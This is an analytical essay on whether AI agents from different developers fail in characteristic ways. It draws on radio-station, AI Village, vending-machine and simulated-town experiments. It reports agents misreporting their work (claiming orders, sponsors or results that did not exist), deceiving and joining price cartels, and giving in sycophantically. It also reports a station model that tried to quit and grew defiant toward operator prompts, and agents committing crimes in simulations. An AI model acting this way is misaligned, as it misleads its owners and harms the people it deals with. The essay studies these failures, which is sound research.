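# Do AI models from different developers fail in their own characteristic ways when they act autonomously?

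## What a failure signature would be

A failure signature is a pattern of failures that recurs in one AI model, or across one developer's models, and sets it apart from others. In *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026), the start-up Andon Labs describes giving four models the same instruction to run a radio station. Anthropic's Claude took up political campaigning, and Google's Gemini put one catchphrase into nearly every broadcast. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports that xAI's Grok mixed its private reasoning into what it said on air and claimed sponsors it did not have. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT went wrong least, and that its slow prose was closer to short stories than to radio.

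One station per developer is not enough to show where such differences come from. Claude's campaigning might be a trait of every Claude model, a quirk of one release, an effect of the software that ran the station, or a chance result of that month's news. A model may also have a failure signature that its developer's other models don't share. The claim that a developer has a signature is much stronger, because it has to hold for models trained at different times and for different purposes.

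### Models, agents and long runs

A language model by itself returns only text. To run a shop, it needs software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, carries out the actions specified in its text, and controls when it stops. This software is called the harness, and the model and harness together make an agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that testing an agent means "evaluating the harness and the model working together".

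A run is one complete execution of an agent on one task, and a trajectory is the full record of what the agent saw, wrote and did at each step. The trajectory is distinct from the result. Anthropic notes that a booking agent might end with "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation. A version is one released model, such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Sol, and a family is all the versions from one developer, whether they succeed one another or are available at the same time.

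Someone chatting with a model sees every reply and can object, but an agent may take hundreds of steps with nobody looking. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) calculates how errors accumulate in the simplest case, where each step succeeds with the same probability p and no error is repaired. The chance of completing t steps without an error is pᵗ, which drops to one half after about ln 0.5 / ln p steps. That is 69 steps at 99% success per step and 693 at 99.9%. Differences between models that hardly show in a single answer can therefore become easy to see in a long run.

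The agent also reads its own earlier output as context for the next step. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running sum, gave them everything needed to do it, and then altered the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. Models did worse at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. This was true of larger models too, but not of "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports a related weakness. Extra blocks of text in the context disrupted a counter that the model wrote and read back at every step far more than they disrupted its handling of the current item.

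This feedback can turn a slight habit into a pattern that fills a whole run, which short tests would miss. It can also do this with an accident, such as one odd sentence on the first day that the model goes on imitating. A pattern in a single long run is therefore probably weaker evidence of a model's character than it seems.

### Four failures an observer can count

"Preachy" and "spineless" are impressions. Comparing models requires failures that two people reading the same trajectory would count roughly the same number of times. For example, an agent might run a small grocery, where it orders stock, sets prices, answers customers and reports to the owner every evening.

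Confabulation is stating as fact something the model made up, including actions it did not take. For example, the agent tells the owner that it ordered forty cartons of milk, but the trajectory contains no order. The observer counts such claims as a share of all the claims the agent makes about its work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) apply a similar criterion to final reports in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They count an agent as overclaiming when its own record contradicts what it reports having done, which requires no judgment about its intent or the quality of its work. The observer has to read the trajectory and cannot rely on success scores, because common tool-use benchmarks give a made-up result and an honest report of failure the same score, as *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out.

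Sycophancy is giving in to people, or flattering them, at the expense of the facts or the task. For example, a customer demands 30% off, the agent correctly replies that no such discount exists, and after the third complaint it grants one. The measure is the share of correctly refused demands that the agent later grants without new evidence. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) measures nearly the same thing in conversation. It excludes cases where the model agreed from the outset and counts how many of the rest end with the model adopting the user's answer after three rounds of pushing. It also distinguishes a flip, where the model drops an answer it can reach by itself, from deference, where it follows a confident user on a problem it cannot solve.

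The words "without new evidence" matter. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) requires a model to keep its answer under pressure and change it in response to evidence, and counts a failure to do either as sycophancy. By that definition, an agent that ignores a valid voucher is also sycophantic, which is a rather broad use of the word. Agents may also be more sycophantic than chat tests suggest. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), more turns and more chances to revise increased sycophancy, and accuracy under false pressure fell by an average of 6.3 percentage points.

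Blandness is repetitive, generic or empty output. The agent posts "Fresh products, great prices!" every morning for three weeks, and tells a customer who asks which cheese melts best that the shop has something for every taste. An observer can count near-duplicate messages, or questions that got no specific answer. Repeated actions should be counted separately. *DeLoop* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which agents ran out of steps mainly because they repeated earlier content, and reports that such loops persist even when the agent has summaries designed to preserve its past actions. Blandness is the least precise of the four categories, since some repetition is correct, such as giving the same opening hours every day.

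Moralizing is unrequested moral judgment, lecturing or campaigning. For example, a customer who orders energy drinks gets a paragraph on the ethics of the drinks industry with the receipt, and a week later the shop's newsletter calls for a boycott. The observer counts messages containing a moral verdict that neither the customer nor the task called for. Refusing to sell beer to a fifteen-year-old does not count, because the law requires the refusal.

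A program can check a claimed order against the order log. Most of the other counts need a human or a model to read the text, so the results depend on how reliable that reader is. Yang and colleagues had two models judge every reply. The judges agreed on at least 95.7% of replies for every model tested, and three human annotators agreed with their consensus on 118 of 120 test items. Model judges were less reliable in Gurram's *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026). Their agreement with humans ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, depending on the judge and the wording of its prompt. The same 306 trajectories from an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 63.4% under a crude text-matching rule and 5.6% when a program checked which tools the agent had actually used.

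### Five tests

A failure signature must be stable and distinguishable. The failure should recur when the same agent repeats the same task, as well as on different tasks, under different harnesses and in later versions. It should also be rarer, or take a different form, in other developers' models.

Repeated runs matter because an agent's results vary from one run to the next. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate will succeed three times in a row only 42% of the time. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) already uses the phrase "failure-mode signatures" and reports that Claude invents data when it cannot reach its sources, OpenAI's o3 makes arithmetic and citation errors, and Gemini crashes. But the number of o3's answers tagged as written without reading the files fell from 20 to 3 between two rounds, which the paper attributes to run-to-run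 variance. If one count can change that much by chance, the other reported failures also need to be checked in a second round.

The kind of task can affect behavior more than the choice of model does. In the Yang data, eight models from eight developers almost never conceded an easily checked fact (1.3% of conversations) but endorsed a user's personal choice in 77%. The full statistical model scored 0.523 on a measure of explanatory power. Removing the kind of question lowered that score by 0.485, while removing the identity of the AI model lowered it by 0.139. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether failures recur. They took an explanation of one failure, built "sibling tasks" that kept the suspected trigger but changed the subject matter or file format, and ran the same agent again. They tried 94 explanations on at least three siblings each. The failure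 never recurred for 48 of them, and it recurred on two thirds of the siblings or more for only 20. A convincing explanation of a failure in one run is therefore weak evidence that the agent tends to fail that way.

The harness can cause failures that seem to come from the model. Gurram found that agents reported tool results without running any tool in 0 to 42.5% of trajectories, depending on the model. Much of this came from a harness rule that ended the run as soon as the model wrote a final answer, even if the same message also requested an action. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of trajectories in this harness and in 93.5% under another interface. Testing models across different harnesses can help separate the two effects, and *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) does this with eight model-harness combinations. Smyth and colleagues instead ran each proprietary model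 in its developer's own harness. That is realistic and adequate for a buyer who will use the two together, but it cannot separate the model's effects from the harness's.

Whether a failure survives into a later version of a model depends partly on how specifically we describe it. *Why AI Systems Can't Help Developing Personalities* (Pillay, 2026) reports an example from the AI Village, a long experiment in which models share weekly challenges. Gemini 2.5 Pro became convinced that the world was against it and gave up. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, showed similar paranoia but looked for something to do about it. The failure carried over if we describe it as paranoia, but not if we describe it as becoming paranoid and giving up.

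Comparing models from different developers rules out shared failures as signatures. Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models to review sets of files. When a model left files unopened, its report misled the reader in 59% to 96% of runs, depending on the model. Confabulation itself is therefore unlikely to be one developer's signature, though its frequency or form might be.

An invented example shows how the tests can give different results. Two developers, North and South, each have an older and a newer version of their model. Each cell shows the number of runs, out of 20, in which the agent claimed to have taken at least one action it never took.

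| Version | Running a shop | Booking travel | Reviewing files |
|---|---|---|---|
| North 1 | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| North 2 | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| South 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| South 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |

North 1 confabulates in most runs of every task. It does so more often than South's models in the shop and in travel booking, but they do just as badly in file review. North 2 still confabulates in most runs only in the shop. Looking only at the shop would therefore suggest that North's models make things up and South's do not, while looking only at how the two newer versions review files would suggest the opposite. Small gaps mean nothing here, since an agent with a true rate of 65% will often confabulate in anywhere from 11 to 15 runs out of 20. If all the runs used one harness, the table also can't show whether these patterns would hold in another.

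### How much of the variation belongs to the model

These tests yield degrees more often than a plain yes or no. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, expresses one part of the answer as a number: of all the variation in a behavior, the share that lies between models and not between runs of the same model. As a formula,

ICC = variance between models / (variance between models + variance within models).

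Suppose one model's runs split evenly between 10 and 14 made-up claims, and another's between 6 and 10. The averages are 12 and 8, each 2 away from the midpoint of 10, so the variance between models is 2² = 4. Every run is also 2 away from its own model's average, so the variance within models is 4 as well, and the ICC is 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5. If the averages stay the same but the runs vary more, splitting evenly between 6 and 18 for one model and between 2 and 14 for the other, the variance within models rises to 6² = 36 and the ICC falls to 4 / (4 + 36) = 0.1. The models still differ on average, but a single run is weak evidence of which one produced it.

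*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines 318 measurable features of how agents act and write, after subtracting the estimated effects of task and harness. Of these, 179 were stable across runs of the same model on the same task, 118 of those were also stable across tasks, and 79 of those had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of at least 0.10. That threshold is low for judging a single run but reasonable for averages over many runs. Even a high ICC would not establish a developer's signature, because the calculation groups runs by model, and two versions from the same developer may differ as much as models from rival developers.

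### Who needs to know

A shop owner choosing an agent wants to know how widely a track record applies. If failures depend on the developer, experience with last year's version is a fair guide to this year's. If they depend on the version, every upgrade needs new tests. If they depend on the harness, changing that software may help more than changing the model.

Knowing an agent's signature helps its owner decide what to monitor first. An owner whose agent tends to confabulate should compare its reports with the logs, while one whose agent gives in to customers should audit discounts. An owner who checks the wrong thing can miss failures that affect the work. In the file reviews of Smyth and colleagues, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

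Combining agents makes sense if they fail differently, because one can then catch another's mistakes. It works less well if the checking agent adopts the mistake itself. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximize profit in a simulated fund, while messages urged them to pursue low emissions instead. Nearly all the models kept to the profit goal when they ran the fund from the start, but several abandoned it when they took over from a weaker model that had already strayed. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the trading experiments. Pillay describes something similar in the AI Village, where other models came to accept Gemini 2.5 Pro's false belief that their systems were broken.

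## Three answers and where they disagree

People who have read large numbers of trajectories disagree about why agents fail in the ways they do. One view, called the trait view here, is that a model carries its own tendencies from task to task and from harness to harness. On the setting view, most failures either come from the task, the harness and the history an agent builds up, or are common to all models, and observers read a "personality" into a few vivid runs. On the version view, models do have characteristic failures, but these belong to a particular version, because every round of training can add or remove them. The views overlap more than these summaries suggest, and Andon Labs and the team behind the AI Village each supply evidence for more than one.

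### The case for traits

Zhao and colleagues start from users' frequent reports that different agents feel like different colleagues. They test whether a behavior is stable across runs, consistent across tasks and different between models. Each test rules out one way a behavior could look like a trait by accident. To subtract the effects of task and harness, they use a statistical model that also has a term for each AI model. Without that term, the estimated effect of a harness used mostly by one model would include that model's habits, and subtracting it would remove them.

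The behaviors that pass come from 80 models and 50 harnesses and fall into six dimensions, such as how often an agent states a plan and how much it analyzes before it acts. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model's profile is "a property of the model itself". This is good evidence that models have lasting habits, but weaker evidence that they fail in characteristic ways, because rarely stating a plan is not in itself a failure.

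Andon Labs' radio stations provide examples of actual failures. All four models had the same instruction, so the instruction alone cannot explain why one station campaigned and another repeated a catchphrase. The team at Sage, which runs the AI Village, describes differences between whole model families. After observing eleven models over five months, it saw OpenAI's models as fond of spreadsheets and unreliable about facts, and Anthropic's as earnest, steady workers. The models in the Village shared the same goals and chat room, which makes these differences harder to attribute to their environment.

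### The case for the setting

A failure that every model shares is not characteristic of any one developer. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 trajectories by hand and found four patterns that "cut across model families and task types". Agents acted on guesses they could have checked, replaced missing items with plausible substitutes, got distracted by irrelevant data, and broke down under load. Roig studied only three models, none from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI. But *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* tested agents built on harnesses from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and it also reports that "the failure mechanisms recur across combinations" of model and harness.

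*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), an audit of 6,028 trajectories, provides evidence for both sides. Wrong facts and faulty algorithms were among the dominant errors for every frontier model in the audit, whichever harness it used. But the models differed in working style. GPT-5.4 tended either to finish quickly or to give up on hard tasks, while Claude models kept a steady pace regardless of difficulty.

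A second argument is that some failures come from the combination of a model and its harness, not from either alone. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an interface one model uses easily may be hard for another. Some failures appear only when a particular harness interprets a particular model's output. On this account, an observer who describes an agent's character is describing the model and harness together, and shouldn't attribute all of it to the model.

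The Sage team also gives a reason to doubt its own character sketches, which is that an agent's behavior depends partly on its history. Agents in the AI Village write their own memory notes and reread them at every step. An agent whose notes list dozens of broken buttons will take its next misclick for another broken button, and a human's correction adds only one line to the notes to counter those dozens. The agents also prompt one another most of the time, so pessimism in one agent's messages can spread to the others. The same model might have behaved quite differently if its first week had gone better.

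Finally, a small number of long runs will tend to look like distinct personalities whether or not the models differ. Suppose that every long run picks up one of ten equally likely quirks, regardless of the model. Four radio stations run by the same model would then show four different quirks about half the time (10 × 9 × 8 × 7 / 10,000 = 0.504). Only a second set of stations could show whether each model develops the same quirk again. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that one Claude model initiated every price-fixing agreement in five runs of a simulated vending-machine business. The company cautioned "against over-reading one evaluation" and ran 24 more.

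### The case for versions

The main evidence that signatures come and go is from the same vending-machine simulation. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did not show the deception seen in three earlier Claude models. Less than two weeks later, the Fable 5 report described a partial return of that deception. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5 had joined price cartels but Opus 5.5 refused to. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model to lie in the simulation; until then, GPT models had been Andon Labs' example of success without misconduct.

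Andon Labs argues that models are drawn to bad behavior "if their training environment rewards them for it". Each version has its own training, so each can learn different habits. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe how this might work. A language model first learns from text to simulate many characters, and later training "elicits and refines" one of them, the Assistant. Another round of training could produce a somewhat different Assistant.

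But that mechanism could also produce a signature shared by a developer's models. A developer that keeps the same training data, reward methods and idea of a good assistant might well get a similar character in each version. The persona model therefore explains how a signature could change between versions, but does not show that it usually does.

Nearly everything Zhao and colleagues claim is compatible with the version view, because they describe profiles as belonging to models, not developers. They also find that profiles shift over time. Across their whole collection, newer models use cooperative words such as "we", "please" and "thanks" much less, which Zhao and colleagues tentatively attribute to training that rewards terse, plan-driven work. So when one developer's models change character, the change may partly reflect what the whole industry was doing that year.

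### The same dispute about people

Psychologists had a similar argument about human character. Researchers going back to Hartshorne and May, who studied schoolchildren in 1928, had assumed that if conscientiousness is a trait, the most conscientious child in one situation should also be among the most conscientious in another. They usually measured this by correlating people's behavior in two situations, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. Walter Mischel reviewed this research in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) and argued that the correlations, which rarely exceeded about 0.3, were too low to support the usual picture of traits.

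A correlation of 0.3 is weak. If the scores follow a bell curve, a person who is above the median in one situation has about a 60% chance of being above it in another, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

Mischel left open the possibility that people have a stable character. Four decades later, he wrote that researchers had been "looking in the wrong places" for it, because they expected it to show up as a fixed ranking of people. Someone might react consistently to each kind of situation and still rank differently relative to others from one situation to the next. An AI model that reliably invents orders in a shop but never invents bookings would be consistent in this sense.

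Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure of anyone. Someone may be short-tempered one morning because of a bad night's sleep. Over many occasions such accidents tend to cancel out, as the textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* explains, so a person's average is more predictable than any one act. If behavior on any two occasions correlates at r, then the correlation between two averages, each taken over k different occasions, is

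k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r = 0.3 and k = 10, this comes to 3 / 3.7, or about 0.81. A person who is above the median on one average now has about an 80% chance of being above it on the other. Mischel and Epstein could therefore both be right about the same people. Larsen's *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* found much the same pattern in 42 people who reported their feelings on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions. Single responses were seldom very consistent, but averages tended to be stable and consistent.

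Averaging past behavior helps much less in predicting a single act. Chance influences cancel out over a long record, but they still affect the next act. However long the record, its correlation with one new act cannot exceed the square root of r, which is about 0.55 when r is 0.3. At that correlation, even someone with a perfect record of a person's past would correctly guess which side of the median the next act falls on only about 68% of the time. A shop owner who knows that an agent makes up many orders can budget for the losses but still can't tell whether tonight's report is true.

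Epstein's reply also depends on which occasions go into the average. Averaging ten runs of the same shop task removes only the differences between runs, so the result shows how a model behaves in that shop. Learning how the model behaves in general requires different tasks.

Zhao and colleagues draw on both sides of this dispute, taking their cross-task test from Epstein and their threshold of 0.3 from Mischel. The threshold is fairly lenient, because they correlate averages over many runs, while Mischel's figure describes mostly single behaviors. Some features easily exceed it, such as the share of an agent's behavior that consists of reflection, which has an average correlation of 0.71 between tasks. But the ICC for reflection is only 0.12, so after the adjustment for task and harness, 88% of the variation is between runs of the same model. As with people, the averages are consistent, but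 you can learn little about a model from a single run.

AI agents are easier to study than people in one respect, because a researcher can restart the same model from the same first day as often as the budget allows. They are harder to study in another, because developers retrain models and release them under new version numbers. This doesn't happen with people, so the older dispute has no counterpart to the version view.

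### The points that divide the views

**Recurrence across tasks.** The trait view predicts that the models that confabulate most in a shop task will also tend to confabulate most when they review files or book travel. If the models' ranking changes with every task, even after averaging over many runs, that favors the setting view. A model that fails only on one kind of trigger, but does so every time, would support a narrower form of the trait view. The version view makes no prediction here, because a single version could be consistent across tasks.

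**Setting and history.** Researchers can test this view by moving a model to another harness, clearing its memory, or restarting it several times from the same point. The view loses support if a failure persists through all these changes, and gains support if the failure disappears in the new harness or develops in only one restart out of ten.

A failure can also come from the particular combination of model and harness. Zhang and colleagues measure this with an "interaction residual", the gap between a pair's actual result and the result expected from the averages for its model and its harness. Suppose 75% of runs finish properly across all pairs, compared with 80% of one model's runs and 70% of one harness's runs. The expected rate for that pair is 80 + 70 − 75 = 75%. If only 60% of its runs finish properly, the residual is −15 percentage points. Researchers could calculate the same residual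 for made-up claims or granted discounts. Large residuals would weaken the trait view even if the models' overall averages differed.

**Overlap between developers.** A developer has a signature only if its models fail more like one another than like its rivals' models. If two Claude models differ as much as a Claude and a GPT, that supports the version view. If all models show the same failures at about the same rates, that supports the setting view, which covers failures that all models share. Similar kinds of failure at very different rates would still be consistent with developer traits.

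**Survival into the next version.** A family signature should persist when a developer replaces one version with the next and the task and harness stay the same. The version view predicts that many signatures will disappear and some will come back. One pair of versions can't show which view is right, because even a real family signature may have an exception. The old version also has to run again alongside the new one. If two batches of runs from the old version differ from each other as much as they differ from the new version's runs, the apparent change is probably chance. Comparing rival models released at about the same time can also show whether the whole industry moved in the same direction.

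## Radio stations, a shared village and simulated towns run by different models

Four experiments let models from several developers act for long stretches with little instruction. In one, the models ran radio stations. In another, they shared a chat room and worked toward common goals. In the third they had no task at all, and in the fourth they lived together in simulated towns. Models behaved strikingly differently from one another in all four, but the experiments vary a lot in how often they repeated a run with the same model and conditions.

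### The radio stations

Andon Labs published its account of the stations on 13 May 2026, after five to six months of broadcasting. Each model started with $20 and the instruction "Develop your own radio personality and turn a profit", which Shimabukuro (2026) quotes in an article he wrote with ChatGPT's help. Andon also told the models, in effect, to assume they would be on air forever. They could find and buy songs, plan the schedule, keep the queue filled around the clock, search the web, reply to listeners on X, read their audience figures and manage their money.

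Andon replaced models during the experiment. Android Authority's *Gemini, Claude, and ChatGPT were asked to run a radio station* names the four in use when the experiment became public. The Decoder adds that the Claude station had earlier run on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and had used Opus 4.7 since April, and that Andon started using Grok 4.3 in May. The table also gives audience and revenue figures for the weeks after the public launch on 14 May. Shimabukuro takes these figures from an Andon update of 7 July.

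| Station | Model in May 2026 | Hours listened | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Frequencies | Claude Opus 4.7 (earlier Haiku 4.5) | 11,200 | $2,662 |
| Backlink Broadcast | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9,700 | $1,948 |
| OpenAIR | GPT-5.5 | 4,300 | $586 |
| Grok and Roll Radio | Grok 4.3 (from May) | 2,400 | $505 |

Haiku 4.5 ran the political campaign. On air it named the victim of a shooting by US immigration officers in Minneapolis, condemned the White House, and spent the rest of its budget on protest songs. It also talked about unions, strikes and work-life balance, and it tried to quit. On 4 March it told listeners that the system was "designed to keep me performing" and referred them to immigrant-rights organizations. Andon added automatic messages of encouragement to keep the station going. According to the company, the model treated these messages as if they came from an authority figure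 and became defiant.

Andon thought Gemini's station was the best of the four at first, with a warm and natural style. After 96 hours it started to pair historical disasters with unsuitable songs. For example, it paired the Bhola cyclone, which killed 500,000 people, with Pitbull's "Timber". Its commentary then filled with corporate jargon, and its use of the phrase "Stay in the manifest" rose from 80 times a day to 229, or about once every six minutes. For 84 days in a row, about 99% of its commentary included the phrase, and all of it followed one template.

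Broadcasts on Grok's station included stray fragments of LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and one segment consisted only of the word "post". Grok announced deals with "xAI sponsors" and "crypto sponsors" that did not exist. It also repeated the same weather message every three minutes for 84 days, or about 40,000 times. Grok 4.3 then failed in nearly the opposite way, as only about 3% of its 5,404 messages contained anything to be spoken on air. Andon thought those few sounded more human than any of the station's earlier broadcasts, though.

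Claude's station stood out for taking sides, but GPT's was unusual in how little it discussed politics. It talked about record producers and release years instead. It mentioned real political figures and bodies 1.3 times a day on average and never more than 11 times in one day, while each of the other three stations passed 100 mentions on several days.

The activism came before Opus 4.7, a larger and later model, but a reader who knows only the list of models from May would attribute it to Opus 4.7. The station has apparently been calmer under Opus 4.7, even though the new model took over a running station and its history. This supports the version view only weakly, because the news had also moved on and Andon at some point moved all the stations to a different harness.

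Andon calls Claude's choice of cause "probably arbitrary" and expects that other news would have radicalized the station over something else. Andon is in effect claiming that Haiku 4.5 has a general tendency to campaign. That may well be right, but a single Haiku station is not enough to confirm it.

The setting also influenced the results. Gemini's template and Grok's weather message both lasted 84 days. A change that affected several stations at once, or the period of broadcasts Andon analyzed, would explain this match better than causes specific to each model. Claude's station also stopped running under the same conditions as the others once Andon began sending it encouragement.

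Until the launch in May, the stations had almost no listeners, and their only sponsorship was a $45 deal that Gemini closed. Thousands of people then tuned in, some of them intending to manipulate the hosts. According to Shimabukuro, Grok accepted one dollar from a listener and named the payer as a major sponsor 131 times, and listeners persuaded Gemini to play a Nazi marching song, for which it later apologized. Claude's station, which often greeted listeners individually, had 41% of all listening time. Andon paused Grok's station because it had become so bad.

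Grok's claims about sponsors were the closest thing to a recurring failure in the experiment. Its station first invented sponsors and later exaggerated a real one, possibly under a different version of the model. But a new version would have inherited months of talk about sponsors, so the repetition could have come from the station's history rather than from the model.

### The AI Village

In the AI Village, several models from one developer can run side by side. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and a typical shared goal is to complete as many games as possible in a week. The project began in April 2025. The descriptions of the model families come from Tekofsky's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*, from about five months later.

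The description of OpenAI's models is based largely on o3, which made up a contact list of 93 people, a phone, a budget and a set of merchandise sales. It also spent weeks formatting spreadsheets while the other agents worked on the goal. Other OpenAI models behaved differently. GPT-4o was inactive for much of its time, GPT-4.1 flooded the chat, and GPT-5 seemed free of these problems in its first weeks, although it started its first goal by making a spreadsheet.

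Among Anthropic's steady workers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slow but reliable, and Claude Opus 4 won the contest to sell merchandise by a wide margin. But Opus 4 overstated its results by a factor of two or more, which is confabulation or close to it, so OpenAI's models were not the only ones to give unreliable reports. This similarity is easy to miss because o3 got a reputation in the Village for inventing things, while Opus 4 got one for hard work with some boasting.

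Google had a single model in the Village, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which blamed bugs for its own misplaced clicks and eventually posted a plea for help. After a pep talk from the staff, it kept trying but still complained of bugs. Grok 4 had been there for a week, and Tekofsky found it bland. This is too little evidence to characterize Google's models as a family, or Grok 4 itself.

Observers who expect o3 to invent things will also tend to count its other mistakes as inventions. The agents once could not find a data file for their project and asked the staff for help. The staff couldn't find it either and concluded that the agents had made it up, as they had made up other files before. The file existed, but o3 had failed to give it a name.

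The AI Village team later published counts for twelve agents over 24 weeks. The agents' running times ranged from 2 to 286 hours. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 ran for more than 200 hours, and the other eight ran for 50 hours or less. Any comparison of model families based on these counts is therefore mostly a comparison of two Claude models with one model each from OpenAI and Google.

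The counts also contradict the picture of Gemini as the Village's unhappy member. The team scored every agent's messages with a standard list of positive and negative words. The share of negative words was below 6% for every agent, and Gemini's was barely above o3's and below Claude Opus 4.1's. Gemini's negative score did peak around 15 July, close to the day of its plea for help. Its messages showed a real pattern of distress, but this looks more like an episode than a steady trait.

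OpenAI models led on all the measures of style. GPT-4o was the most cheerful, o3 had the richest vocabulary, and GPT-5 wrote the longest sentences and used no contractions. The team warns that half of the twelve agents came from OpenAI, so by chance alone its models would lead on any three given measures 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Each measure also had a different leader, so the results are weak evidence of a shared OpenAI style. The team attributes differences in how much the agents chatted mainly to the speed of each model's connection and to the harness.

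None of these counts covers the failures that made the agents famous. Nobody in either account counted how many facts o3 invented per hour of work or compared them with Opus 4's inflated results. The claims that OpenAI's models confabulate and Anthropic's keep to the task are impressions from people who watched the agents daily, and are useful mainly as hypotheses.

The counts also stop in 2025, and every developer in the Village has released newer models since. The most relevant later observation is Pillay's, that Gemini 3 Pro shared its predecessor's paranoia. This similarity between two Google models is better evidence of a developer-wide trait than anything in the 2025 portraits, though it is also an impression.

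### Agents without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each under the same conditions to see whether each would repeat its behavior. Neither Andon nor the Village did this. Szeider's prompt told the agent it had no external task and could do what it wanted. The agent worked in ten cycles, and at the end of each it wrote a private note that it received at the start of the next. It could also store memories and send messages to a human operator, who mostly just answered questions.

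Szeider sorted the eighteen runs into three patterns. Some agents gave themselves a project. One o3 agent designed a search algorithm inspired by ants, wrote code for it, and found four bugs by reading through it, since it could not run anything. Other agents experimented on themselves, like the Gemini agent that predicted its next action and got it wrong. The remaining agents philosophized about their own nature.

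| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the six models each did the same kind of thing in every run. If behavior were unrelated to the model, this would be unlikely, since randomly shuffling the eighteen labels gives three or more such models only about 1% of the time. But the calculation assumes the labels are sound, and Szeider created the categories from the same runs he then sorted into them.

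Low temperature settings may also have contributed to the agreement. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and Szeider set it between 0 and 0.2, which makes repeated runs more alike. But this can't fully explain the agreement, because GPT-5 and Grok 4 both ran at 0, and GPT-5's runs all agreed while Grok 4 did something different each time.

The difference between developers is clearest for OpenAI, whose two models account for six of the seven project runs. Anthropic's two models differ from each other if experiments and philosophy count as separate patterns. If they count as one, because both are about the agent itself, all six Anthropic runs fall into that pattern, but so do all three Gemini runs. The data therefore distinguish OpenAI's models from the rest fairly well, but distinguish the rest from one another much less. None of the three patterns was a failure, because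 nobody had asked the agents for anything in particular.

Five of Szeider's six models also spent time in the AI Village, so the two settings can be roughly compared. Claude Opus 4.1 philosophized in all three of Szeider's runs, but in the Village, where it had goals, it struck Tekofsky as earnest and capable. Gemini 2.5 Pro complained for months in the Village about its faulty computer, but neither it nor any other agent in Szeider's study expressed displeasure with its tools. These two models may have lasting tendencies, but whether they show seems to depend on the agent's task and how long it has been frustrated.

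In another test relevant to the radio stations, Szeider swapped in a different model after the tenth cycle. The new model inherited the whole history and then had to rate its own level of conscious experience from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human). Grok 4 gave itself an average of 1.0 with its own histories and 9.3 with those of Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 varied less, staying between 1.0 and 3.7 whichever history it had. These are only questionnaire answers, but they suggest that a model can take over a predecessor's character along with its records, and that some models do this far more readily than others.

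### The simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns in which Emergence AI, a company that builds AI agents, tried to keep everything the same except the model. Every town had ten agents and the same rules, starting resources and set of ten roles. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The agents had more than 120 tools, which let them talk, publish, vote on laws, pay one another, steal, punch and set fire to buildings. They had to earn credits to renew their energy, and they died if it reached zero. Each run lasted 15 days.

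The figures below come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own summary of May 2026, except those in the last column, which come from Akkil and colleagues. Crimes are punches, thefts and arson that succeeded. Deceptions are lies the researchers could confirm against the town's records.

| Town | Crimes | Votes in favor | Alive at the end | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 98% | 10 of 10 | 18 |
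| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 55–85% | 10 of 10 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 55–85% | 0 of 10 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | no votes | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 55–85% | 3 of 10 | 12 |

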